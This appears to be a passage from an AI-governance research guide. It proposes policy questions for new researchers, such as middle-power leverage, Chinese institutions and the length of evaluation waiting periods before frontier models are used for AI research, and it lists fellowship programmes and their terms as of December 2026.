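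What can a middle power do within a year to influence developers abroad? Its ministers need to know whether to focus on bargaining or on preparation at home. The Netherlands, for example, has potential influence through ASML's chip-making machines, and Malaysia through the data centres it hosts for foreign companies. A researcher could choose one country and one source of influence, list the alternative suppliers, and then use trade data and interviews to estimate how quickly others could replace it and how they might retaliate. If replacement would take years, the government could demand incident warnings or a role in testing. If it would take months, the government may achieve more by joining other countries' AI institutes in work on verification, as IFP recommends.

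Which Chinese institution could order a company to stop internal AI research, and do its officials treat automated research as a separate danger? American officials need to know whom to call through the new incident channel, and whether that person can act. A researcher who reads Chinese could search laws, draft standards and officials' speeches, and record who wrote each document and what legal power they have. The first step is to write a glossary, because the two governments already use different terms for the subject of their dialogue. If a body with the power to stop research already discusses the danger, negotiators could propose shared limits; otherwise they should begin with shared definitions.

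### How soon the answers will be out of date

The times in this table are rough judgements. The answers at the top should last longest.

| Question | Background | Time needed | How long the answer lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers | Law | 3–4 months | Years, unless Congress or a court changes the law |
| Triggers | Political science | 6–9 months | Several years |
| Chinese institutions | Area studies, with Chinese | 6–12 months | One to two years |
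| Middle powers | Political science, trade | 4–6 months | One to two years |
| Access for evaluators | Law, some engineering | 4–6 months | One to two years |
| Statutory definition | Law, some engineering | 3–6 months | One to two years, less if it names particular techniques |
| Gaming of indicators | Economics, accounting | 4–6 months | About a year |
| Waiting period | Economics, some programming | 3 months | About a year |
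| Evidence that changes minds | Statistics, forecasting | 4–6 months | About a year |
| Research and ordinary workloads | Engineering | 6–12 months | Months |
| Smallest useful cluster | Engineering | 3–6 months | Months |

### A sample project on the waiting period

The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen its 14-day wait over time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly short and uses six further generations of Claude as an illustration. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days.

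A researcher could ask how long evaluators need to find a serious fault in a new model before a company uses it for research. Existing work gives a rough idea. The summer pilot at OpenAI took three weeks, METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and Apollo plans to spend four months at OpenAI. All of these are longer than 14 days, though none is a routine check of one new model.

The researcher could also ask whether a different rule would work better. In the earlier example, where each model doubles the speed of research, a 75-day wait stretches ten generations from 360 days to 548 if staff keep working with older models. If the law instead required at least 75 days between frontier models, the first two generations would still take 180 and 90 days, but the other eight would take 75 days each, for a total of 870 days.

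| Week | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Read the proposals and write the question on one page |
| 2 | Ask an evaluator and a congressional aide whether the answer would be useful, then narrow the question |
| 3 | Collect start and end dates of published evaluations |
| 4 | Interview three evaluators about which steps take longest |
| 5 | Interview three more, and separate time spent getting access from time spent testing |
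| 6 | Reproduce the simple model of ten generations |
| 7 | Add long training runs and new models that can do work their predecessors couldn't |
| 8 | Compare waits and minimum intervals of 14 to 180 days |
| 9 | Write a full draft |
| 10 | Send it to an evaluator, an economist and someone likely to disagree |
| 11 | Correct the errors and publish the code |
| 12 | Write a two-page memo and present it to congressional staff |

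A researcher could realistically produce a 15-page paper with public code and a memo that recommends a range of waiting periods. If evaluators said that basic tests take at least 40 days, a law with a 14-day wait would fail at its main purpose. If minimum intervals did better under most assumptions, the drafters should consider them instead. If the right length depended on something only companies know, the law could let an agency set it.

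### Ways in as of December 2026

GovAI's three-month fellowships fit a project of this size. Research track fellows spend two weeks exploring the field before settling on a proposal with their supervisors, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*. Seasonal fellows did some of the work for *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. The applied track offers projects outside traditional research, including some proposed by partners such as the UK's AI Security Institute. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* lists pay of £12,000 plus help with travel to London. Fundit's *GovAI Summer and Winter Fellowships* lists a 22 November deadline for next summer. People who want more time can apply for a one-year research scholar post, which GovAI's *Research Fellow* describes as suitable for those with less experience.

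Forethought gives researchers a lot of freedom to choose their questions. Its *Careers* page says that staff can work in Oxford, in Berkeley or remotely, and that it can sponsor British or American visas for most research roles. In August, researchers could only submit expressions of interest, and Forethought's *Expression of interest* says that applicants won't get a reply by default. An earlier hiring round, described in *(Senior) Research Fellow*, was also open to visitors for three to 12 months. RAND, which ran several of the exercises on AI crises, is another possible employer.

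People who would rather work in government can try the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Its fellowship places people in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Horizon also runs a part-year online programme for people who can't take a full-time placement, described in La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026). Its three-day Washington workshop, which Harvard's *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026) advertised for August, may be the quickest way to test whether the work suits someone. Other routes can also lead into government, and GovAI reports that people from its programmes went on in 2025 to the US Senate and the AI Security Institute, among other places.

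Smaller programmes vary in what they pay. ERA in Cambridge and Pivotal in London fund full-time research, and both can extend good projects by about six months. Arcadia Impact offers unpaid part-time work for people changing career. Through MATS, researchers can work with the AI Futures Project on tabletop exercises and a menu of policies for an intelligence explosion. Anthropic funds fellows to work on its institute's questions, though this funding may affect how readers view a fellow's research on regulating AI companies.

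| Programme | Length and place | Pay | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI seasonal fellowship | 3 months, London | £12,000 | Winter closed 12 July; summer 2027 closed 22 November |
| ERA | 10 weeks, Cambridge | £10,000 | Winter closed 13 September |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks, London | £6,000 or £8,000, plus expenses | Summer 2026 closed 3 May |
| Horizon Fellowship | 1–2 years, mainly Washington | Paid | 2027 closed 30 August |
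| Anthropic Fellowship | 4 months | Funded | By cohort |
| Arcadia Impact | 12 weeks, remote, 8 hours a week | None | Summer 2026 closed 10 May |
| Forethought | Oxford, Berkeley or remote | Salaried | Expressions of interest at any time |

If the 2027 deadlines are similar, the first will be in May. Dates and conditions change, so applicants should check each organisation's page. In the meantime, anyone could start on the legal or modelling questions, since the laws are public and the models run on a laptop. A short published draft would also show a future supervisor what the applicant can do. Independent researchers should find at least one critical reader early, because they have no supervisor to tell them that a question is too broad.

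### Whether to choose this subject

The case for working on this subject depends mostly on timing. Legislators may soon have to decide on reporting rules and waiting periods, and someone who already understands them could help within days. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also makes a case for research now because it reduces the time decision-makers will need to catch up later. An early-career researcher can make a difference because few people work on the details. Congress has heard many arguments about whether to slow AI, but it would still need someone to work out what a "waiting period" should cover.

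Bad timing could also make the work worthless. Congress might decide before a project ends, or AI progress might level off and make the question less important. AI might also soon answer it better than a junior researcher could. Suppose a project would be three times as useful as the best alternative if the decision comes at the right time, and useless otherwise. Then it is the better choice only if the chance of good timing is above one in three. Work on pandemic preparedness or ordinary cyber security has a steadier value, because governments will need both however AI develops.

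How soon AI research is automated also affects how much training to get first. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028. IFP also cites a simple METR model in which AI automates more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, the year someone who began a five-year doctorate in 2027 would finish. If these forecasts are right, a three-month project now would be more useful than a thesis then, though the doctorate could provide skills for a whole career if they are wrong.

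Researchers who can't decide between questions could pick one that teaches them something useful for other work. A lawyer who studies emergency powers could apply that knowledge in a pandemic, and a China specialist who learns which ministry controls AI companies will understand much else about Chinese policy. The engineering questions may suit people who already have the skills, since they can finish before the answers go out of date.
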